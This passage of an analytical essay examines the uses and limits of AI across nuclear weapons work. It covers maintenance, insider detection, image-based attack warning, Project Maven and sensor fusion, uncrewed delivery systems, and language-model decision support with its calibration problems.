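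Verifying old nuclear software would be further complicated by its hardware, because a proof about compiled code depends on a mathematical model of the processor. A proof written for RISC-V does not cover the same library on another machine. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports what is believed to be the first published end-to-end proof for a complete program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers, which is notably harder to model than RISC-V. Similar work would be needed for whatever processor a Cold War system uses. Working from compiled code would still help with old systems, because engineers would not need to trust the compiler or even have the source code.

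They would still need to state what the software is supposed to do, and the people who knew may have retired long ago. Proving that a warning program never crashes is useful, but the program could still report an attack that isn't happening. The 2026 proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the program runs as a single sequence of steps, so they do not cover a failing chip or errors that arise when programs running at the same time interfere with one another.

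### Doors, guards and insiders

A nuclear site can set up its access control, which the phone and weapons-store example introduced, to admit fewer impostors even if it then rejects more authorised people. Suppose a face scanner and a fingerprint reader each accept one impostor in 1,000 and reject one authorised person in 100, and their errors are unrelated. A door that opens only when both accept a person will admit one impostor in a million but reject about two authorised people in 100. That many rejections would be irritating in an office, but a weapons site can station a guard at the door to identify the people wrongly rejected, as long as the guard does not come to treat every rejection as a malfunction.

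Authorised people who turn out to be dangerous are a harder problem. Banks offer a partial precedent because they monitor accounts for behaviour that doesn't fit the customer. At one bank, an Anthropic model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A similar program at a nuclear site could look for unusual patterns in door records, computer use and working hours.

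Banks see fraud every day, though, and customers soon report payments they didn't make, whereas nuclear sites have very few confirmed cases of insiders planning theft or sabotage. The base rate, or how often such cases occur, is therefore tiny. If two of 20,000 employees were real threats, a program that flagged 90 per cent of real threats and only 1 per cent of everyone else would flag, on average, 1.8 real threats and about 200 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

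A missed insider could steal material or sabotage a weapon, so a site might reasonably accept many false alarms. But false alarms harm security as well as the people involved. Suspending someone on a false alarm removes a trained person from duty. If staff learn that unusual behaviour can end a career, they may also hide drinking, debt or depression from supervisors and doctors, and such disclosures are a main source of genuine warnings. Investigators who clear 200 people in a row may stop looking carefully. A flag that leads to a quiet conversation does far less harm than one that automatically withdraws access, although a program with few confirmed cases to learn from is a weak basis for either.

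### Commercial models in weapons laboratories

In weapons science, the nuclear enterprise already uses commercial AI as a finished product. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs and maintains American warheads, announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3, a language model built for multi-step reasoning. Venado is on a classified network and serves researchers at all the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency responsible for the warheads. When it announced its agreement with OpenAI earlier that year, Los Alamos said the models were for national security research and could reason expertly about a broad range of scientific problems. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that NNSA research on Venado includes work on how plutonium ages.

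Other commercial technology has followed. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing service for secret weapons data, set up with Amazon Web Services. In mid-July, NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around NVIDIA hardware. The agency is also applying AI to design and manufacturing. NNSA (2026) says that AI, supercomputing and 3D printing made it faster and cheaper to take Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, from design to flight testing.

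These announcements are good evidence of adoption but much weaker evidence of benefit, because they come from organisations with an interest in the projects' success. Aires Tide is a proof of concept, and a quick prototype doesn't show that the same methods would produce a weapon component that engineers could certify for decades of service. Data is scarce here too, because production runs are small. A camera system in a car factory can be trained on thousands of defective parts, whereas a workshop that makes a few dozen components may have no defective ones to use.

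When AI carries over into the weapons laboratories, the biggest change is in how scientists can check its answers. The United States has carried out no explosive nuclear test since 1992, so they cannot fully test a new idea about a warhead. Instead, they compare it with computer simulations, records of past tests and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. These comparisons offer many ways to catch a language model's mistake in code or a calculation, but they help less when its suggestion concerns conditions that neither the past tests nor the new experiments cover.

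### Lower risk, but not outside the always/never rule

People generally regard these tasks as the safer places to begin using AI. Many of them give frequent feedback, because staff can see whether a predicted breakdown happens. Someone usually has time to check the output, and most mistakes are reversible. For example, a technician can put back a part, and a guard can readmit a colleague. These conditions don't hold for a false attack warning that leaves ten minutes to decide.

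These advantages are weaker in the nuclear versions than in the civilian ones, however. Feedback is slow where equipment sits idle, and rare where the threat is an insider. McDonnell and colleagues place the safety and security of weapons among the areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk, but say its effect on operations and maintenance could go either way. They also count a botched attempt to use a nuclear weapon as a nuclear risk, alongside accidental and unauthorised use, so a maintenance failure can be a nuclear risk as well as an expense.

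The always/never rule applies to maintenance crews as well as commanders. Suppose a model wrongly advises longer gaps between inspections, and the chance that a missile works falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If the other three factors in the damage-expectancy formula stay at 90 per cent, the result falls from about 66 to 58 per cent, while planners go on using the old figure. A model that sets the schedule for every missile could cause this fault throughout the fleet, whereas a careless mechanic might cause it in one missile.

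Errors in routine work can also threaten the other half of the rule. In 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. AI was not involved. Inventory-tracking software might have caught the mistake, but staff who relied on it might have skipped the visual check that should have caught the mistake.

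One cautious approach would be to let a model's forecasts add maintenance or bring it forward, but never cancel or postpone it. When auditors looked in 2022, none of the conventional services regularly used forecasts to defer scheduled maintenance. Extra maintenance carries its own risks, though, because each unnecessary repair requires people to handle tools and fuel near a weapon. In 1980 a technician servicing a Titan II missile in Arkansas dropped a socket, which fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

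## Image recognition, attack warning and guidance

An attack warning leaves far less time for checking than a maintenance forecast. It also depends on recognising things in images and signals, which AI already does in many civilian products. Phones sort photographs by what is in them, and hospital software marks possible tumours on scans. Since 2017 the US military has applied similar methods to drone and satellite images through Project Maven. People who propose AI for nuclear warning can therefore point to almost ten years of conventional military experience.

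### From a score to an alarm

An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network slides small patterns of weights, called filters, across the grid. Each filter produces a high number wherever it meets its pattern, such as a dark edge beside a light one. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into parts, perhaps a row of wheels under a long cylinder. The last layer multiplies each of these features by a weight and adds up the results. The total, s, can be any number, so a final formula squeezes it between 0 and 1:

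score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. It is safe to read 0.95 as a 95 per cent chance that the photograph shows a missile launcher only if somebody has checked that about 95 in 100 photographs with that score do show one. Even then, it is safe only for photographs like those in the check.

Someone also has to choose a threshold above which the program raises an alarm. Here are invented results for a classifier that scores 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show a launcher:

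| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Photographs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 11% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 180 | 65% | 82% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 finds 27 more launchers and adds 171 false alarms. A better model or a sharper camera can reduce both kinds of mistake, but with the same model and camera, fewer misses mean more false alarms. The right setting depends on which mistake is worse, and governments disagree about that. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), American officials worry most about a warning of an attack that isn't happening, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a surprise strike that could disarm them. The two countries could therefore sensibly choose different thresholds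 for the same software.

The same logic applies to a signal such as the heat of a rocket. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) works through an example for an infrared sensor on a satellite in high orbit, with the threshold set so that random noise crosses it only one time in a million. If the noise follows a bell curve, that threshold is about 4.75 times the noise's typical size. The exhaust of a long-range missile is about 780,000 times as strong as the noise, so the sensor is practically certain to detect it. The airframe of an SR-71, a very fast American spy plane, is 7.8 times as strong as the noise, and the sensor detects it 99.89 per cent of the time. A civilian jet's signal is a tenth as strong as the SR-71's and almost never triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 3.1 times the noise would raise random false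 alarms to one in a thousand, and the jet would trigger an alarm about one time in a hundred.

These are calculations, not measurements, and they assume that only random noise causes false alarms. But sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. A reflection as bright as a missile will pass any threshold low enough to detect a missile. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge the warning on other grounds, and he reported a malfunction.

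### What Project Maven has measured

Project Maven began because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon approved it in April 2017, after a start-up had trained, for $120,000, a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. By the end of that year the software was in use in Somalia. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. During a later raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

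Other early reports were much more favourable. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure of about 80 per cent for accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and buildings one week into combat trials. Both figures could be right. In the bottom row of the table, the classifier judges 82 per cent of photographs correctly although 65 per cent of its alarms are false, because the empty photographs it ignores count as correct judgements. An operator who sees only the alarms would call the same software unreliable.

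In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's vision models, now says it has improved them to "meet or exceed" human performance, but its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* gives no figure with that claim. The models have probably improved a great deal, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

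The evidence for greater speed and scale is far better. Maven's developers began training models on satellite photographs in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used the system to find possible targets for Ukrainian forces, and passed on 267 on its busiest day. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a targeting team of about 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from a CSET case study, *Building the Tech Coalition*, which describes the result as equal efficiency in firing artillery. By 2024 one American command was feeding the system data from 179 sources, and computer-vision models were drawing yellow boxes around possible targets in live video for people to confirm. In the war against Iran in 2026, the system helped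 American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical capability on 22 June.

None of those figures shows how many of the targets were correct. CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous because people validate the labels. One officer in Manson's book described that validation as "Accept. Accept. Accept." *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and quotes a former US official who thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

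There is also no good evidence that Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose. The software may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules and carried out many more strikes in Somalia from 2017. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about AI-generated assessments based on intelligence that nobody has adequately checked.

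Maven is therefore an awkward precedent for nuclear warning. A targeting team gains a lot by processing ten times as many images, even with some errors, because it has thousands of targets to find. A warning centre needs to know how often an alarm is right and how often the system misses an attack. The public record on Maven has the least information about these rates.

### Weeks of warning, minutes of warning

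Strategic warning comes days or weeks before a possible attack, from patterns of activity such as submarines leaving port early or fuel trucks gathering at a missile base. Tactical warning comes minutes before impact, from sensors that have detected missiles in flight. AI could contribute to both, but one resembles civilian work more than the other.

For strategic warning, a model could count the vehicles at each missile base in every new satellite photograph and alert an analyst when the number was unusual. Investment firms already count cars in shops' car parks similarly to estimate sales. The analyst would normally have time to request another photograph or check the count against other intelligence. Similar software could help one state track another's missiles and submarines, which could influence nuclear decisions even if no nuclear force used the software.

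The civilian comparison fails when someone has to decide what the activity means. A shop eventually publishes its sales, so the investment firm can check its estimates. Horowitz and colleagues point out that no data exist on what reliably comes before a pre-emptive nuclear attack, because nobody has launched one. A model can learn what is normal at a base and report departures from it, but it cannot learn which of them mean war. A country preparing to attack may also look much like one preparing to launch its missiles quickly because it fears an attack.

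The Soviet Union tried to automate this judgement during the Cold War. The KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, meant to calculate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first by comparing Soviet and American strength. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted the leadership's belief that the United States wanted the ability to strike first. The program turned those reports into numbers that seemed to confirm the belief, and many of the leaders were trained engineers who may have found numbers especially convincing. VRYAN added to Soviet fears in 1983, when NATO held its Able Archer exercise and the Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some of its forces.

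Tactical warning is a more clearly defined task: determining whether a rocket has taken off and where it is going. Machine-learning software can be trained on many real examples, because every space launch and missile test produces heat and a track that sensors can record. Agahi describes several ways that machine learning could add to the existing rule-based software, such as comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones or spotting unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

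Strategic warning resembles civilian work in the images it uses and the pace at which it proceeds, but leaders need a different kind of conclusion from it. Tactical warning starts from a physical question that engineers can test, but it must meet a deadline unlike any in a shop or a hospital. Even a correctly detected launch may not be an attack. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that briefly resembled an American missile but was carrying scientific instruments.

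### Combining the sensors

Many proposals would use AI to merge evidence from all the sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, already has a system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner report that it has helped operators assess threats faster. American tactical warning software also merges data from several command centres, using older rule-based methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

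In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for software to combine radar, satellite images, video and classified reports on space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* specifies that new data must reach the user within five seconds, and ideally two. The software would send its results both to people and directly to automated command systems. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence. The same satellites and radars detect conventional and nuclear missiles, so the software's results could matter for nuclear warning too, although the request is not specifically for that purpose.

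Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, works only if the sensors' faults are unrelated. If one fault caused false readings in both sensors, a fusion program that treated the readings as independent would count the same evidence twice. If that fault occurred one night in a thousand, the program would put the nightly chance of a double false alarm at one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Fusion can also introduce a shared fault, because a program that processes both the satellite and the radar data can corrupt both.

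The best argument for AI in warning is that better information gives leaders more time. A system that quickly identified a faulty sensor could end a false alarm before it reached the president, and one that confirmed a real attack sooner would leave more minutes for the decision. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that better detection would reduce the chance of missing an attack, and a first strike is more likely to succeed if it goes undetected. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop were not sure that leaders would gain time in practice. They noted that fast analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster, and that training or changes in doctrine might give them more time with less risk.

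The main argument against having a machine combine the evidence is that it makes a false alarm more persuasive. If the satellite crew reports missiles and the radar crew sees nothing, a commander can hear the disagreement, but a single score of 97 per cent hides it. The wording of an alert can also make a false alarm more persuasive. In 1983 Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a bright light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that "flash" would have been more accurate, though the operator would then have needed an extra moment to interpret it. The DIU request partly addresses this problem by asking for confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, though it is unclear whether anyone would read that record with ten minutes left.

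Having a person approve the result doesn't necessarily solve the problem. During the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say both times, but they trusted incorrect signals from their radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI given all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly what the sensors would report in one. Recognizing the error required information from outside that data.

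This argument depends on where the AI gets its data. In 1979 officers discovered the mistake by checking with the sensor sites, which were reporting no missiles. An AI that took its data directly from those sites might have detected the conflict in seconds, but one connected downstream of the tape would have made the same mistake, as Lin says. Warning systems therefore need a source of information that the fusion program doesn't control, and the simplest may be a telephone call to a radar station.

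Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) doubt in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that AI alone would ever set off nuclear use, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. But people are most likely to believe a false alarm when tension is high. Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms from even an excellent detector could be false.

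### An AI that argues no attack is happening

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an AI that would build the strongest case it can that an attack warning is false. In his account, commanders in a nuclear crisis face two kinds of stress. One comes from having too much information and too little time, and existing warning systems already reduce it by filtering data on its way up the chain of command. The other comes from fear of starting a war by mistake, and the proposed AI would help with this second kind.

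People have played this role before. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. During the 1983 NATO exercise, the American general Leonard Perroots advised against raising readiness in response to Soviet military activity. Both men acted largely on instinct. Sankaran wants a more reliable source of doubt, so he would train the AI on past false alarms so that it could quickly compare a new warning with them.

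The training data is weak because nuclear warning systems have produced few serious false alarms, and those had little in common: a training tape in 1979, a faulty computer chip in 1980, sunlight on clouds in 1983. A model trained on these cases could learn to recognise mistakes that engineers have already fixed. Many useful checks might not need machine learning. Ordinary software can calculate whether the sun, a cloud bank and a satellite are aligned, look for an announced space launch, and check whether an exercise is under way.

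An enemy would also want to make a real attack look like a known malfunction, which is the most dangerous way to defeat this system. How much that matters depends on the country using it. A state whose submarines will survive an attack can believe a false reassurance for half an hour and still retaliate later, but a state that fears losing all its forces can't count on that. The second kind of state would probably be less willing to install an AI whose output favours waiting. For the first kind, Sankaran's idea has an advantage over other uses of AI in warning, because people who trust the machine too much will err towards restraint.

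### From self-driving cars to missile guidance

Image recognition also helps vehicles navigate. A self-driving car repeatedly estimates its position, identifies the objects around it, plans a path and steers. A small drone can do the same, and some drones now use a camera to follow a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* names autonomous nuclear-weapon systems and nuclear command as the areas most likely to use advances in AI first.

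Most nuclear missiles need these abilities less than a car does because they have no traffic to avoid. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to stored coordinates, navigating by measuring its own motion and sometimes by sighting stars. Cruise missiles, which fly low like small aircraft, are closer to self-driving vehicles. American ones have compared the ground below with stored maps since the Cold War, long before modern machine learning.

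Route planning is a stronger case for transfer. Lin suggests using AI before a conflict to find the best flight path for a cruise missile. The planner can divide a map into squares and estimate the risk that enemy defences will shoot the missile down in each one. If those risks are independent, the missile's chance of surviving a route is the product of its chances of surviving each square. A route through three squares with a 5 per cent risk each gives about an 86 per cent chance of survival (0.95³), while a longer route through ten squares with a 1 per cent risk each gives about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰). If the planner gives each square a score of −ln(1 − risk), where ln is the natural logarithm, the safest route is the one with the lowest total score. A car's navigation software solves the same problem when it finds the route with the lowest total travel time.

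Planners have time to check such a route, and Lin counts time for human review and the existence of commercial versions as signs of a safer application. The risk in each square is uncertain because nobody can test estimates of enemy air defences until the missile flies, whereas drivers test a navigation company's estimates every day.

Terminal guidance, which steers a weapon in its last moments, is less useful to nuclear forces than to conventional ones. A drone with a small explosive charge has to hit a vehicle to destroy it, but a nuclear warhead can miss by a hundred metres and still destroy most targets. Guidance that could recognise targets might help against ships and mobile launchers. But if the weapon could choose its own target, a recognition error might widen a war or even lead to a strike on an uninvolved country. Self-driving car companies have learned about errors from millions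 of kilometres of driving, but nuclear forces will never have a comparable record.

### Bombers without crews

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish delivery vehicles, such as missiles, which carry a warhead to a target and don't return, from launch platforms, such as bombers and submarines, which can patrol and return. Automation has guided delivery vehicles for decades, but platforms have always had crews. The paper is mainly about what would happen if platforms operated without them.

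An uncrewed bomber could stay in the air far longer than a crewed one. Crews of the American B-2 have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours when the paper appeared. A country afraid of losing its bombers on the ground could keep some of them in the air, and might then feel less pressure to use them early. It could also send them out as a visible signal in a crisis and then recall them.

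The disadvantage of a nuclear-armed drone is that nobody on board has physical control of the weapon. The decision to start a nuclear war would depend on a radio link and the aircraft's software, both of which can fail. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and Iran obtained its technology. The crisis would have been far more serious if the drone had carried a nuclear weapon. Hacking is also more dangerous when there is no crew to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

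The United States has been cautious about uncrewed nuclear bombers. In 2016 General Rand preferred a crew on the nuclear missions of the optionally crewed B-21. This was consistent with an earlier Air Force planning document, which suggested that uncrewed nuclear strike might not be feasible without new safeguards, and that the service might not consider it even then. Other states may decide differently. In 2012 a Russian Air Force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Horowitz and colleagues expect the most interest from states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike, because those states gain most from automation and will accept more risk to get it. Their prediction is based on incentives, which a country's military culture could outweigh.

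### Poseidon and the value of recall

Russia has gone furthest in developing an uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicle. Poseidon, also called Status-6, is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and enough range to cross an ocean. President Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018 and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. Its use of AI is uncertain. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected it to use simple, reliable navigation along a fairly direct route. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target.

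Poseidon's slow speed is a problem whether or not the torpedo uses AI. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. If Russia and the United States agreed to stop fighting on the first day, the torpedo could still destroy New York on the second unless Russia could call it back. Radio works poorly under water, so a recall order might not arrive.

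The ability to recall a weapon is always useful, but governments can usually still negotiate after a mistake with a conventional one. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and the crisis passed. A single nuclear warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people and provoke retaliation before anyone had explained the error. Leaders can't recall a ballistic missile either, but they can recall a bomber if they discover during its hours of flight that a warning was false.

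The ability to recall a weapon also creates a way to interfere with it. An enemy who could forge the recall message could stop a valid attack, which would break the "always" half of the always/never rule. Hackers might also be able to break in through the radio receiver. Removing the link prevents this interference but also makes recall impossible.

Uncrewed vehicles also need an instruction for what to do when their radio link fails. Many commercial drones fly home or land, which is sensible when the worst outcome is a lost drone. If a nuclear-armed drone did that, an enemy could stop its attack by jamming the link. If it carried on to its target, a broken antenna could start a nuclear war. During the Cold War, American bomber crews sent towards the Soviet Union had orders to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded message to continue. An uncrewed bomber could follow the same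 rule, but it would have no crew to notice if something was wrong with the message.

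## Planning and decision support with language models

Much of the work of planning nuclear operations and advising leaders is reading and writing documents, which language models now do routinely in ordinary offices. In less than a year, American forces went from using language models widely for paperwork to using them in a major war. Some analysts now want nuclear planners to use them too.

### From paperwork to targets

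In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial language models. The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users that month, and by June 2026 the platform had 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop (2026), a defence technology news site. Google's Gemini was available first, and the Pentagon announced versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

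GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Staff can upload files for a model to search, ask for long research reports and build agents. CDO Magazine reports that they have uploaded more than 6.9 million documents and run more than 870,000 agent sessions. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon was also expanding agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to put their models on classified networks. Officials say some tasks now take days instead of months. The usage figures show rapid adoption but don't measure how often the software's answers are right.

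When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, was part of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. The Decoder, summarising reports in the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*, writes that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. These descriptions cover the whole system, so it is unclear which of these tasks Claude did. In June a senior Pentagon official said that American forces had also used Grok in attacks on Iran, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

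CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day were ten times as many as American forces could have struck before Maven. DefenseScoop reported in March that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. By July, O'Connor writes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

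Little is publicly known about the quality of the advice. Media reports attributed the strike on the school in Minab to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answers.

The war also showed a problem with depending on a commercial supplier. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company pressed the Pentagon to agree not to use them for autonomous weapons or surveillance. By then, the company's model, Claude, was already part of the software that helped plan the strikes. A nuclear command that built its planning around one company's model could face a similar dispute and would have to test any replacement from the beginning.

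### How deep the support goes

"Decision support" covers everything from finding a document to telling a president what to do. It helps to separate four depths by what a person can check the output against:

| Depth | Office example | Nuclear example | What a person can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | Find the rules on travel expenses | Find earlier reports on a missile base | The documents themselves |
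| Summarising | Condense fifty emails | Condense a day's reports on an opponent's submarines | The original reports, if there is time to read them |
| Generating options | Draft three delivery schedules | Draft alternative strikes on a set of targets | Calculations of what is feasible, but not the opponent's reaction |
| Recommending | Choose a supplier | Choose between a strike, a warning and waiting | The results of similar choices, if any exist |

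Document retrieval is much the same job in a nuclear headquarters as in an insurance company. The main danger in both is that the search misses a relevant document, because nobody can check a document they don't know about. Staff can test for this by adding known documents to the collection and counting how many the model finds.

Summarising reports with a language model is also similar in conventional and nuclear settings under routine conditions. An officer who doubts a sentence in the summary can check the report behind it. During an attack warning there would be no time for that, so the same software's output would be much harder to check. In a slower crisis, lasting days or weeks, someone could still compare the summary with the original reports.

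Using a language model to generate nuclear options is only partly like using one for other work. Planners can check whether a bomber has the range for a proposed route, or calculate the damage expectancy of a proposed strike, as they already do for plans that people write. But the quality of a nuclear option depends largely on what the opponent does next, and there is no record of how nuclear-armed states respond to nuclear strikes on their forces.

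A recommendation to use nuclear weapons depends entirely on that missing record. Recommendations in conventional war can be partly tested. If Maven recommends a bomb for a bunker, photographs taken the next day may show whether the bomb destroyed it, and thousands of strikes provide thousands of such results, although the photographs cannot show whether a strike was wise. For a nuclear strike, there would be no earlier results to support even the prediction that the weapon would have its intended effect.

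A nuclear command could therefore let staff use models to retrieve and summarise information but not to recommend options. This rule would be hard to enforce through the choice of software alone, because a chatbot that summarises three options will also rank them if an officer types "Which is best?" The rule would also have to cover what people ask.

### What a nuclear staff could gain

Speed is the most obvious benefit. In a slowly escalating conventional war, a nuclear staff might receive thousands of reports a day. A language model could list what had changed since the morning, point out where two reports disagreed and translate an intercepted message, leaving people more time to discuss what it all meant. This argument is stronger when there are days to deliberate than when a decision must be made in ten minutes, because then reading anything uses up scarce time.

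A model could also help planners produce more options. If a president rejected the prepared war plans, it could draft versions with fewer warheads, different targets or only conventional weapons, and planners could check each one. Supporters of limited options argue that without them a president would have to choose between a huge strike and nothing. Critics worry that a strike is easier to order if it looks small. Language models would make limited options easier to produce, but would not resolve this old dispute.

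McDonnell and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate another possible benefit, that software could counterbalance hawkish advisers. In October 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet troops on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. Software has no career or service budget to protect, so it might set out the case for waiting when officers were reluctant to.

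But a model in 1962 would have worked from the same intelligence as the generals, which missed those short-range warheads. Kennedy also had advisers who argued against bombing. A counterweight would be most useful to a leader whose advisers all agreed, but that leader might also choose a model that agreed with them. The argument also assumes that a language model would be less hawkish than a general, an assumption researchers have begun to test.

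### A forecast in percentages

The most specific recent proposal comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, rules out letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons but wants AI to forecast how an opponent would respond to American actions. The model would combine profiles of Chinese leaders with China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side thought was at stake. Peters imagines asking it what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. It might answer:

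- 68 per cent: large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- 20 per cent: no response
- 10 per cent: a nuclear strike on the American base in Guam
- 2 per cent: a nuclear strike on Hawaii

These figures are invented to show the form of the output. Together they imply a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear response. Peters also suggests using the model after a Chinese nuclear first strike, to compare American responses by how likely each is to end the war or to provoke full-scale retaliation. Commanders would treat the model's output as one input among several. Peters concludes that if AI can predict an opponent's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

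Calibration is one test of a forecaster who gives percentages. About a fifth of all the events given a 20 per cent chance should happen. Weather forecasters can check this easily. Over 1,000 days with a 20 per cent forecast of rain, a calibrated forecaster should see about 200 wet days. If the days are independent, the number will usually fall between about 175 and 225. Three hundred wet days would show that the forecasts were too low.

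A forecast needs more than calibration to be useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who says "20 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher percentages on days when it rains than on dry days.

For nuclear crises, even the calibration test is almost impossible. Suppose that the model gives a 10 per cent chance of a strike on Guam and the strike doesn't happen. That result is what anyone would expect if the true chance were 10 per cent, 1 per cent or zero. To reject the 10 per cent figure by the usual statistical standard, analysts would need 29 comparable crises in a row without a strike:

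0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05

They would need 149 for the 2 per cent figure. There have been only a handful of serious crises between nuclear-armed states, and they differed greatly from one another.

Acting on the forecast would make it even harder to check. If a president cancelled the attack on Hainan because of the 12 per cent figure, nobody would learn how China would have responded. Chinese officials who knew how the American model worked could also feed it misleading signals, whereas the weather doesn't react to forecasts.

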